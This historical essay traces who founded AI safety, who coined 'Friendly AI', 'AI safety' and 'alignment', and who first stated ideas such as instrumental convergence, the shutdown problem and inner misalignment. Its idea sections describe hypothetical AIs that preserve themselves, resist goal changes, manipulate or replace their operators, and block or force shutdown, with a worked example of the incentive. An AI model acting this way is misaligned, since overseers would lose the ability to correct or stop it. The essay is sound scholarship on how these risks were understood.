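Altman may not have been serious. A Bloomberg newsletter, reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), noted that his posts could be read as trolling, since he was crediting Yudkowsky with hastening what Yudkowsky most feared. Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling, and Altman declined to comment. But Altman also wrote in the follow-up that he thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If he believed that, the remark was a compliment by his standards, though an insult by those of Yudkowsky, who has said that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created.

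Altman is a good witness to his own reasons for co-founding OpenAI. But he was only one of several founders, and he had something to gain from sharing responsibility for the AI race with a prominent critic. Any influence Yudkowsky had on him in 2015 was probably indirect, because Yudkowsky posted in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. The influence could have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people, such as Elon Musk, another co-founder, whom Yudkowsky helped convince of the danger, according to the Bloomberg newsletter. The posts are decent evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas reached powerful people and moved them to act, but poor evidence about who founded AI safety, unless founding OpenAI counts as part of that. Many of OpenAI's critics in the field would say it does not.

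### What Yudkowsky says about his own role

In the TED talk, Yudkowsky claimed credit for founding the field. He said he had tried to start the project early so that people would be less rushed later, but added, "I consider myself to have failed." By his own measure, founding the field is worth little unless the field solves the problem in time.

His strongest statement about his own importance is in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a June 2022 LessWrong post that lists reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Near the end he complains that nobody else had written such a list during the roughly five years he was busy with other things. He argues that to be his peer, a researcher must be able to write the document unprompted, not just agree with it. He concludes that humanity has only one person who can write it, because he is still the one doing so 21 years after he started working on the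 problem. He presents this as bad news and adds that he tried hard to replace himself.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, disagreed in a reply the same month. He thought the list mostly collected points that people had made before, and that its choice of topics reflected Yudkowsky's interests. In his view, researchers were already making more careful arguments elsewhere, including in a report by his research center that described at least ten difficulties of similar severity. If he is right, other researchers had not written such a list because they were doing more valuable writing instead.

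The test also came too late to be much evidence about who founded the field. By 2022, almost anyone inclined to worry about AI would have read Yudkowsky, or somebody influenced by him, before working out the arguments alone, so the test cannot show how many people would have reached those arguments if he had never published them. The absence of a similar document in 2001 would be better evidence, but even that might only mean that people who shared the worry had other jobs.

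Yudkowsky does not seem to want a history centered on himself. Roose reports that Yudkowsky at first resisted being profiled, arguing that rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped the profile might persuade others to join his cause.

### How far the claim holds

Of the seven meanings of founding, setting up an institution gives Yudkowsky his strongest claim. No earlier organization in the chronology worked on keeping advanced AI safe. But his institute, MIRI, began with a different purpose and calls him its co-founder.

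He also has a strong claim as a recruiter, especially for the years before 2014. By the late 2010s he shared that role with Bostrom, Singer and several organizations. Credit for persuasion is harder to divide. Altman's and Musk's interest shows that his arguments spread widely, but Bostrom's book reached some of the same people, and those who read both may not know which one persuaded them. His 2023 essay in Time and his 2025 book with Soares came too late to have played a part in the field's founding.

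Yudkowsky has a weaker claim to having named the field. He introduced the term "Friendly AI", but researchers now call their work safety or alignment. Wiener and Good stated the idea behind the field before he did, though he may have been the first to make some of the more exact arguments, which have to be dated one by one.

The claim that Yudkowsky founded the field alone fails on funding and mostly fails on academic respectability. The Atkinses and later donors paid for the work, and Yudkowsky had no university post to give it academic standing. It gained some recognition when two established computer scientists, Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed his ideas about designing Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook. Undergraduates could then encounter his work in class because Russell and Norvig had included it.

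A defender could reply that no single contribution matters much, and that Yudkowsky is the founder because he made so many of them when almost nobody else was making any. This is the best argument for giving him the title, and it fits the earlier point that someone who combines several contributions is harder to replace than someone who makes one. But Bostrom also combined several: from a post at Oxford, he founded an institute, wrote the book that brought the subject to a wide public, and drew people into the work. Yudkowsky started earlier, which may justify calling him the first founder, but not the sole founder.

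## Who coined the field's names

Yudkowsky called the subject "Friendly AI", a name now rarely used. Researchers now call it "AI safety" or "AI alignment", and popular accounts trace those names to two academic computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell. Both attributions are weaker than they look, partly because coining a name takes several steps, which different people may take.

A field's name typically starts as an ordinary phrase that someone uses in passing. Someone else adopts it as a label, and an institute or conference uses it in documents that other people cite. Once the name is established, people tend to credit whoever put it in a title, because titles are easy to search, while a suggestion made in conversation may leave no record.

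### "Friendly AI"

The name "Friendly AI" is easy to attribute to Yudkowsky, who used it in the title of his 2001 book-length design. Nobody seems to have put forward an earlier user. The name also spread beyond his institute. Russell and Norvig discussed Friendly AI in their textbook, and Yampolskiy listed "Friendliness" among the keywords of *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012).

People took the name "Friendly AI" literally, but Yudkowsky meant an AI that was safe and useful, whether or not it had a friendly manner. In a 2025 comment on *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader recalled that this technical meaning had confused people. According to an account from inside MIRI, "Friendly AI research" had always covered the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim. The institute also wanted a more neutral name because "friendly"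 made it sound as if the only task was to give a machine good values.

### "AI safety"

Yampolskiy works at the University of Louisville, whose news service credits him with the name. UofL News' *Q&A* (2024) says he "coined the term 'AI safety' in a 2011 publication". The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025), which announces a prize for him, uses nearly the same words. A podcast blurb, The Diary Of CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), gives the year as 2010. So does his own account: Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, wrote that "we coined" the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" that year, along with "AI Safety" as its shorthand. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke.)

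The two dates are compatible, since he could have thought of the name in 2010 and presented it in 2011. But his employer, an organization giving him an award and a podcast promoting his appearance are not independent sources, and all of them may be repeating his own account.

The 2011 publication was a talk at a conference in Thessaloniki, later printed as an eight-page paper, Yampolskiy (2013), *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. In the abstract, Yampolskiy objects to letting machines make ethical decisions and to giving them rights, and instead proposes "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". He challenges other scientists to build systems that can prove they are safe even while they improve themselves.

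The paper's title calls the field "artificial intelligence safety engineering", a longer name than the one he gets credit for. In a later book chapter, he wrote that this was his term for a new field, and used "AI safety research" as a shorter form. By his own account, other people had already begun concrete work in the area, and he cited another researcher's papers from 1998, 2003 and 2004. He traced one common proposal, keeping a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, to the engineer Eric Drexler in 1986.

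Whether he was the first to say "AI safety" is much harder to establish. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that someone may have used the phrase informally before him, and note that a researcher named Rodd wrote of "Safe AI" in 1995. A single old mailing-list post could disprove anyone's claim to have been the first to join two such common words. Engineers also routinely attach "safety" to the name of a technology, as in "nuclear safety" or "aviation safety". In the discovery model above, the phrase has a high m, meaning that many people were in a position to find it, so it would very likely have turned up without him.

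There is better evidence that Yampolskiy promoted the name early, though he did not use it consistently at first. The keywords of his other paper in the same conference volume include "AI-Box", "Machine Ethics" and "Friendliness", but not "AI safety". He then wrote *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. The paper again proposed a science of safety engineering, now based on "maximizing for what humans value", which brought the proposal closer to Yudkowsky's project. It came out under the institute's old name and listed many rival names then in use for the subject.

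By August 2014 the institute, now MIRI, was writing about AI safety engineering. Yampolskiy has a documented link to MIRI through his work with Fox, but he was not the only possible source of the term. MIRI (2014) discussed machines such as Mars rovers, which have to make irreversible decisions without human help, and quoted engineers who doubted that anyone could fully test such systems. People who read that literature would have seen the word "safety" constantly.

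The phrase became the field's usual name a little later, for reasons that had little to do with Yampolskiy. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger dates its adoption to about 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as an example. This is one participant's interpretation, but it fits the content of that agenda better than the idea that researchers simply took the name from a conference paper.

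Yampolskiy therefore has a good claim to have proposed and defined "AI safety engineering" as the name of a field. It remains unproven that he coined "AI safety", and others deserve most of the credit for popularizing that term.

### "AI alignment"

The phrase "value alignment" was in print long before anyone used it to name a field. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) wrote about the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent with different aims and needs incentives to make the agent serve their interests. In their version, the agent is a machine that perceives the world differently from its user. They proved that the conditions for trust between the two can always be created. A 2004 symposium paper also discussed aligning an artificial agent's objectives with human utility.

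The 2002 paper's subject is close to what people now call alignment, but few researchers followed it up. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, later counted only 18 citations. He thought Russell might have got the phrase from it, but had no evidence either way.

The word "alignment" was also becoming more common in research generally. According to a count in Language Log, it got about a tenth as many search hits as the word "results" in the early 1970s, and about 1.6 times as many in 2010 to 2014. Most of those papers probably had nothing to do with AI, but a word this common could easily have occurred to several people.

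The modern name dates from the autumn of 2014. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalled that Russell suggested the term to the institute that year, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI shortened "value alignment" to "alignment" because it regarded teaching a machine human values as only part of the problem. Bensinger also reported that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23 but had changed to "aligned AI" by November 20. The finished paper was titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

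Russell used the phrase in print at about the same time. In a comment for the online magazine Edge, he wrote that AI researchers should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and he called this task "the value alignment problem". A bibliography dates the comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell 2014), to November 14, which would fall within the four weeks when MIRI changed its drafts. However, the bibliography's summary covers several contributors' views, so the date may be for the whole exchange. A reader at the time complained that Russell's comment had appeared much later than the others. If it appeared too late to influence the drafts, as it may have, a private suggestion like the one Bensinger remembered better explains the change.

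According to Dalrymple, Bensinger took the name from Russell's essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano was using it by 2016, though he still preferred "AI control". Christiano has said he switched to "AI alignment" in 2017, at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI, and moved his blog to a new address to match. In April 2018 Rohin Shah began a newsletter with "alignment" in its name, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the term in 2020, the year Brian Christian published his book *The Alignment Problem*. Dalrymple concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment", including in the names of teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, descends at least partly from MIRI's. Russell moved away from the word and put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

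This history suggests that Russell coined the name, and a reference page written for Yudkowsky's version of the subject explicitly credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But a man who co-hosted an event with Russell wrote that he asked him about it there, and that Russell said he had not coined the problem's name.

The report is second-hand and gives neither the exact question nor Russell's exact words. Bensinger's account is also a recollection, though he was present and could check part of it against dated drafts. Neither man had an obvious motive to distort the story, since Bensinger was crediting someone outside his institute and Russell was declining credit. Their statements are also compatible, because Russell could have suggested a phrase to MIRI that he had heard or read elsewhere, without having coined it.

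The drafts show when MIRI changed its name for the subject, but not who proposed the change. Russell's essay shows that he used "value alignment" in 2014, though the phrase had already appeared in the 2002 paper. Most likely, Russell brought "value alignment" to MIRI, and MIRI turned "alignment" into the name of a field and persuaded others to use it. Yudkowsky helped persuade them. This evidence gives little reason to call him the coiner, and the Language Log commenter who credited the name to him "or at least someone in his circles" admitted not knowing whose idea the change was.

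### Control over scope

People care about the field's names because they affect which work counts as part of it. Yudkowsky defined alignment as the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and had to be wrestled around. He objected that "AI safety" made the problem sound separate from building AI, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up.

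Christiano called this a terrible definition. Almost everyone who works on AI expects their work to lead to good outcomes, so nearly everything would count, including research that only makes systems more capable. He uses "alignment" for the narrower problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want. Suppose researchers know that an AI wants to kill people, but they get useful work from it while keeping it too ignorant to succeed. One participant who preferred the broad definition called this a central example of alignment research, but on Christiano's definition the system is not aligned. The same participant argued that researchers need a word for the outcome they want, or they may lose sight of it while solving a neater technical problem.

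The word "safety" has caused similar trouble. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe an "Engineering Conception", which defines AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They find it in work by Weidinger and colleagues, who used it to bring AI safety and AI ethics under one discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that it excludes projects that their own definition, based on preventing harm, would include. Yampolskiy's full name for the field might also have excluded such projects if people had kept the word "engineering".

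Instead, the meaning of "AI safety" broadened, which brought allies but made the term less precise. Krueger recalls that when he became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had promoted the longer term to recover the meaning that "AI safety" had lost, and Burden and colleagues also use it. Krueger adds that the Trump administration and technology interests later used the association between "safety" and work on racial and gender bias to dismiss other concerns, including extinction. Some people responded by renaming their work "AI security".

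The meaning of "alignment" also changed once alignment techniques became useful for making products. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger writes that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, continued whatever text it received instead of following instructions. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use, and many researchers began to use the word for getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger objects that a system can fail at this because it lacks the ability, whatever its aims, and that a company that calls its model aligned may mean only that it seems aligned. The 2026 conference of a leading AI association had an alignment track that covered governance and public participation as well as superintelligence. That scope is far broader than Christiano's definition and overlaps with much of what others call safety.

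MIRI thus got much of the field to use its word but not to keep its definition. A researcher recently told Krueger that he worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier.

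## Who first stated the main ideas

The case that advanced AI could be catastrophic rests on a few arguments, and people disagree about who first made each one. In the New York Times profile that DT Next republished, Yudkowsky "calls" two of the ideas orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and he "called" a third the intelligence explosion, so a reader could easily conclude that all three are his.

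Luke Muehlhauser argued against founder-centered histories in 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, writing as lukeprog (2012), he compiled a timeline of arguments about catastrophic AI from 1863 to 1993. He concluded that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men" but had changed over decades as they passed from person to person. Although his institute was built around Yudkowsky, he hoped the timeline would reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

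### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 paper usually gets credit for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Burden and colleagues call it the first statement of the idea, and History of Information goes further in an entry titled *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. It would be the last invention people needed to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

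Good had said most of this six years earlier. The 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962, and he attached three earlier references to the famous passage. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), an IBM research lecture dated June 2, 1959, described machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurred. He added that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The lecture is clearer about safety than the 1965 passage, which relies on the machine to tell people how to control it.

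The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1949 lecture. He said that above a certain level of complexity, the building of machines by machines could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. But he was talking about complexity and self-reproduction. I. J. Good added that designing machines requires intelligence, so each improvement in machine intelligence would make the next one easier. Good deserves the credit he gets for the idea, but it should be dated to 1959.

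### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard form in 2012. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A critic who thinks real intelligence includes moral wisdom may therefore reject the thesis without disagreeing with what Bostrom meant.

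People often confuse the thesis with the weaker claim that AIs won't automatically be nice, which could be true even if some goals were impossible for an intelligent being. A blogger at Econlib (2016), for example, replied to a summary of the thesis that made several statements, including that intelligence can serve "any compact goal" and that AIs are "not automatically nice". He agreed with the second and assumed that the others meant roughly the same. Good's 1959 remark already implied the weaker claim, since nobody would need to give machines the aim of serving people if they acquired it by becoming intelligent.

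Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the earliest clear statement of the stronger claim. He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had come close. He thought there was probably no set of facts that could convince every intelligent mind to adopt a particular goal, but added that "we probably can't be entirely sure". His uncertainty is consistent with the account that he did not finish changing his mind about the morality of intelligent machines until 2003. Bostrom therefore has the best claim to credit for both the idea and its name.

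### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. Whatever its goal is, an AI can usually get further toward it by surviving and acquiring resources. An AI could therefore be dangerous without hating anyone, because it could use the atoms in people's bodies for something else.

The standard statements of instrumental convergence come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and from Bostrom, who introduced the phrase in 2012. Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking system would tend to develop five drives: to preserve itself, improve itself, behave rationally, resist changes to its goals and acquire resources. For example, a system cannot achieve its goal if it no longer exists, so almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself.

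Yudkowsky made most of this argument in 2001. In a section headed "Convergent Subgoals", he wrote that some subgoals "will pop up even if not designed", because they serve many different ultimate goals. His examples were survival, self-enhancement, preserving the system's current goals, and converting all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. These cover all five of Omohundro's drives except the drive to behave rationally. He also gave exceptions. A goal that an AI can complete once and for all gives it no reason to survive afterwards, and a mind that wants to end its own existence will not try to preserve itself.

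But Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He thought a subgoal could not override the goals it served, so an AI that cared about people would have no reason to dismantle them. He saw the danger in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong. The idea was one of many in his long design document, while Omohundro made it the subject of a short paper. This probably explains much of the difference in credit. Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* in 2003, so he may also have got the word "convergent" from Yudkowsky.

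The best-known early example may be older still. Yudkowsky described a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which someone asks an AI to solve a famous problem about prime numbers and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so. In his glossary, he recalled first hearing a version of this from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Re: Singurapture* (Marlow, 2001) quotes a message of April 30 in which Yudkowsky pointed Marlow to the example, so he was using it by the spring of 2001. The attribution to Minsky rests only on Yudkowsky's memory, but he had nothing to gain by crediting someone else.

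### The difficulty of specifying human values

People value many things and rarely spell them all out. A machine that pursues an incomplete description of those values could satisfy the description while destroying whatever the description leaves out.

Muehlhauser traces this idea to *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by the science fiction writer Jack Williamson. Its machines follow a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and end up interfering with every part of life and lobotomizing people who resist. Wiener argued the same point in his 1960 essay.

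In 2001, Yudkowsky explained why the problem arises. Someone who asks for a proof wants it for a reason, such as sharing it with other people. If programmers make the proof itself the machine's ultimate goal, they leave out that reason, along with the fact that "you don't want the solution badly enough to kill six billion people". At the time he thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could lead anyone to do this, though he saw subtler versions of the mistake in other people's proposals. LessWrong's old wiki page *Paperclip maximizer* includes his 2008 example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

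Credit usually goes to Yudkowsky and to Bostrom, who called the problem "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence*. Burden and colleagues retell one of Bostrom's examples, which shows why an obvious fix may fail. An AI must make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, and each recount makes success slightly more likely, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

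This example only works for a system that values every tiny increase in the probability of success. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are generally intelligent without obviously maximizing anything, so advanced AI may not do so either. The broader worry about incomplete instructions does not assume that AI maximizes anything, which may be why a storyteller could raise it in 1947.

### Shutdown and corrigibility

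A system is corrigible if its overseers can easily correct it or switch it off. Good explained in 1970 why this might be hard. An ultraintelligent machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who were not afraid of losing their jobs. Later it could replace these operators with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

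In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky connected the problem to how sure an AI is of its goals. An AI that regarded its goals as correct by definition would have a motive to resist any attempt to change them, so he wanted an AI to treat its goals as possibly wrong or incomplete. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom presented the same tendency to preserve goals as reassuring, arguing that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would want to keep it.

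The standard statement is a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, with Yudkowsky among the co-authors. They imagined an AI with a shutdown button and asked how much value it should place on somebody pressing it. In Burden and colleagues' summary, every setting causes trouble:

- If the AI values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.
- If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to make them press it.
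- If it is indifferent between the two, it has a reason to gamble and then force a shutdown unless the gamble pays off.

The last case is the least obvious, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a safe plan and shutdown are each worth 50 to the AI. A risky plan has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 10. But if the AI can force a shutdown whenever the risky plan fails, it gets 50 instead of nothing, which raises the plan's expected value to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. The AI then prefers the risky plan to the safe one.

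Good had described the danger 45 years earlier, including its source in the machine's motives. Soares and colleagues added a test for proposed solutions and found that some simple ones fail it.

### Inner misalignment

Researchers call it outer misalignment when people fail to give an AI the right goal, and inner misalignment when people give it one goal but its internal processes settle on another. The standard account of inner misalignment is a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They started from the fact that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. Training selects a system because it scores well, but that system may be pursuing a goal of its own that happened to produce high scores during training. In new circumstances, pursuing that goal could stop serving the one people gave it.

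Yudkowsky had discussed something similar in 2001 under the name "habituation". An AI that often pursues a subgoal may accumulate habits that promote that subgoal, and the habits may persist after the subgoal stops being useful. He described this as a frequent speculation, so he was not claiming it as his own. He mostly dismissed it, because he expected a capable AI to notice and correct such habits, and expected harmless errors to appear well before catastrophic ones.

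At best, this partly anticipates the 2019 paper. The AI described in 2001 starts with explicit goals and then drifts from them, whereas the AI in the 2019 paper may never have had the intended goal. Yudkowsky and others came closer when they discussed "optimization daemons" in the years before the paper appeared. Hubinger and colleagues gave the problem the definitions and vocabulary that researchers now use.

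### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is probably the most famous example in AI safety, and both Yudkowsky and Bostrom have a claim to it. It always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky refines the goal to the number of paperclips multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts.

Keach Hagey says in her book about Sam Altman that Bostrom originated it. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about him, says the same. The New York Times profile says only that Bostrom popularized it, "based on what Yudkowsky claims is a misunderstanding of an idea of his".

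The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky posted on March 11, 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. He referred to "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", but did not explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from July 28 to August 2, and it was on his website by August 5, nearly five months after Yudkowsky's message. However, authors normally submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March.

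Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier and fuller message. In 2018 he said on a podcast that "as far as I know, it's me", and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody seems to have claimed the money. A search of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a list Yudkowsky founded, found no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's work and later wrote a book chapter together, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence". Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky twice, but not for the paperclip example. The missing citation is only weak evidence that Bostrom didn't think he had borrowed the example, because people seldom cite anyone for a throwaway example. One of them may also have got it from the other in conversation.

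LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* page first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally to Yudkowsky's post to the mailing list. The editors also replaced the paperclips with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" and renamed the page to match. They added a note that the example was originally about inner misalignment, but later changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

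The change of name reflects a disagreement about what the example shows. In the popular version, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well, so the lesson is to be careful what you ask for. In the version Yudkowsky gave in December 2018, people lose control of the AI's goals, which end up looking random to them. The AI makes tiny molecules shaped like paperclips, though nobody asked for them, because they happen to be the most efficient way to satisfy those goals. More careful instructions would prevent the first disaster but not the second, because the second AI never adopted the goal it was given.

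Neither 2003 text quite matches the popular version. Bostrom first uses paperclips to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives and would resist attempts to change its goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. He never says that anyone asked for them. People who retold the story, including the New York Times and Burden and colleagues, seem to have added that request. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the AI even starts out improving the output of a paperclip factory, whereas in Bostrom's paper the AI turns the earth into factories.

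Yudkowsky's 2003 message does not contain his later version either. He mentions no molecules and does not say how the AI came to want paperclips. He was explaining that he would find hostile AIs less disturbing if they had any qualities besides computational intelligence, so his point was about what might replace humanity. Good had made a similar point in 1970, when he described a complex society of machines that would be pointless if none of them were conscious.

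On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the paperclips in a dated text, and Bostrom was the first to publish an argument that used them. Yudkowsky may well have had inner misalignment in mind in 2003, but the evidence is what he said 15 years later. If Minsky told the Riemann story as Yudkowsky remembers, the scenario of an AI consuming the world for a trivial purpose is older than the paperclip version.

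### Anticipations and usable concepts

Muehlhauser's timeline begins with Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Butler could not say which machines were dangerous or how to build a safe one, so his only advice was to destroy them all.

A usable concept lets researchers tell when a problem arises and what would count as solving it. Soares and colleagues' version of the shutdown problem does this, because researchers can check whether a proposed design gives the AI a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. On this view, Soares and colleagues deserve more credit than Good for corrigibility, even though he saw the danger first.

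This rule is biased toward whoever wrote last. Later authors can nearly always be more precise, and they also decide how much precision is enough, so they may claim ideas they only refined. For example, in his 2001 passage on instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky named most of the same drives as Omohundro's paper and said when they would not apply. The passage was already usable, so the rule cannot justify leaving it out, though Omohundro still deserves credit for showing a wider audience why the idea mattered.

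Historians can also make the opposite mistake of reading later ideas into older texts. Muehlhauser finds "convergent instrumental goals" and "the treacherous turn" in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a computer program learns to protect itself, acquires resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The plot does resemble these ideas, but both phrases are Bostrom's, and using them makes the plot sound like a general claim about AI. A fairer test is to restate the older text using only what its author wrote and ask what follows from it. Good's 1970 passage does well on this test because he drew the general conclusion himself, but Yudkowsky's 2003 message fails it as a statement of inner misalignment.

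### First statements compared with usual credit

| Idea | Earliest clear statement found | Standard statement | Usual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959 | Good, 1965 | Good |
| Orthogonality thesis | Bostrom, 2003 | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom |
| Instrumental convergence | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2012 | Omohundro and Bostrom |
| Difficulty of specifying values | Williamson, 1947 (fiction); Wiener, 1960 | Yudkowsky, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
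| Shutdown problem | Good, 1970 | Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Soares and colleagues |
| Inner misalignment | Yudkowsky and others on "optimization daemons", before 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yudkowsky, March 2003 | Bostrom, 2003, usually retold with an order to make paperclips | Bostrom |

In all seven rows, the usual credit goes to whoever wrote the standard statement. That person was also the first to state the idea in only two rows, the intelligence explosion and the orthogonality thesis, and in both the standard text came years after the first one. The other five rows fit Stigler's law. The dates in the second column are the earliest found so far, and new discoveries could only make them earlier.

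The New York Times profile associates three ideas with Yudkowsky, but the intelligence explosion came from Good and the orthogonality thesis mainly from Bostrom. Yudkowsky has a better claim to the third idea, instrumental convergence, than Burden and colleagues' history suggests, since they credit it to Omohundro and Bostrom. Some forum critics say that he mainly reframed other people's ideas, which is true of his work on the difficulty of specifying values but not of his 2001 section on convergent subgoals.

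## People who reached the concern separately

If people came to fear advanced AI without hearing about it from Yudkowsky, the worry did not depend on him. Histories of AI safety name many possible examples, but some of those people had read his work or talked to him. In this section, a person counts as having reached the concern separately if three things are true:

1. A dated document shows the person worrying that AI could escape human control or do catastrophic harm.
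2. No known channel connects that worry to the Singularity Institute or the people around it.
3. The person's own account of the worry gives a different source.

Anyone who wrote before the mid-1990s passes the second part automatically, because Yudkowsky had not yet published anything. Passing is much weaker evidence in later cases, since people can pick up an idea in conversation and leave no record of it. The third part depends on memory and honesty. The test covers only independence from Yudkowsky, so people who pass it may still have borrowed from one another.

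### Turing, Wiener and Vinge

Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking over in two talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC broadcast of May 1951, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species (Turing, 1951). In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time, he predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* (Turing, 1951).

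Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, dismissed it as comic-strip material, and others read it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their status. Turing joked that the pig or the rat might also supersede humanity, but he added that the danger from machines was much closer and could reasonably cause anxiety. He suggested no research on keeping control of machines. He proposed training a machine with one key for pleasure and another for pain, but only to make it intelligent.

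Norbert Wiener made a fuller argument in a lecture in December 1959, which he adapted for *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the people who programmed them, although they were far less intelligent than people overall. Wiener concluded that makers could lose control of a machine that was better or faster than they were at just one task. He argued that an off switch would not solve the problem, because people might not understand what the machine was doing until it was too late. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

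Wiener then considered what happens when a machine's instructions leave something out. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend. Wiener concluded that people should make sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He described most of the modern problem but offered no technical remedy, and mainly advised people to imagine where new techniques might lead. He returned to the theme in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, which The Marginalian (2019) notes won a posthumous National Book Award.

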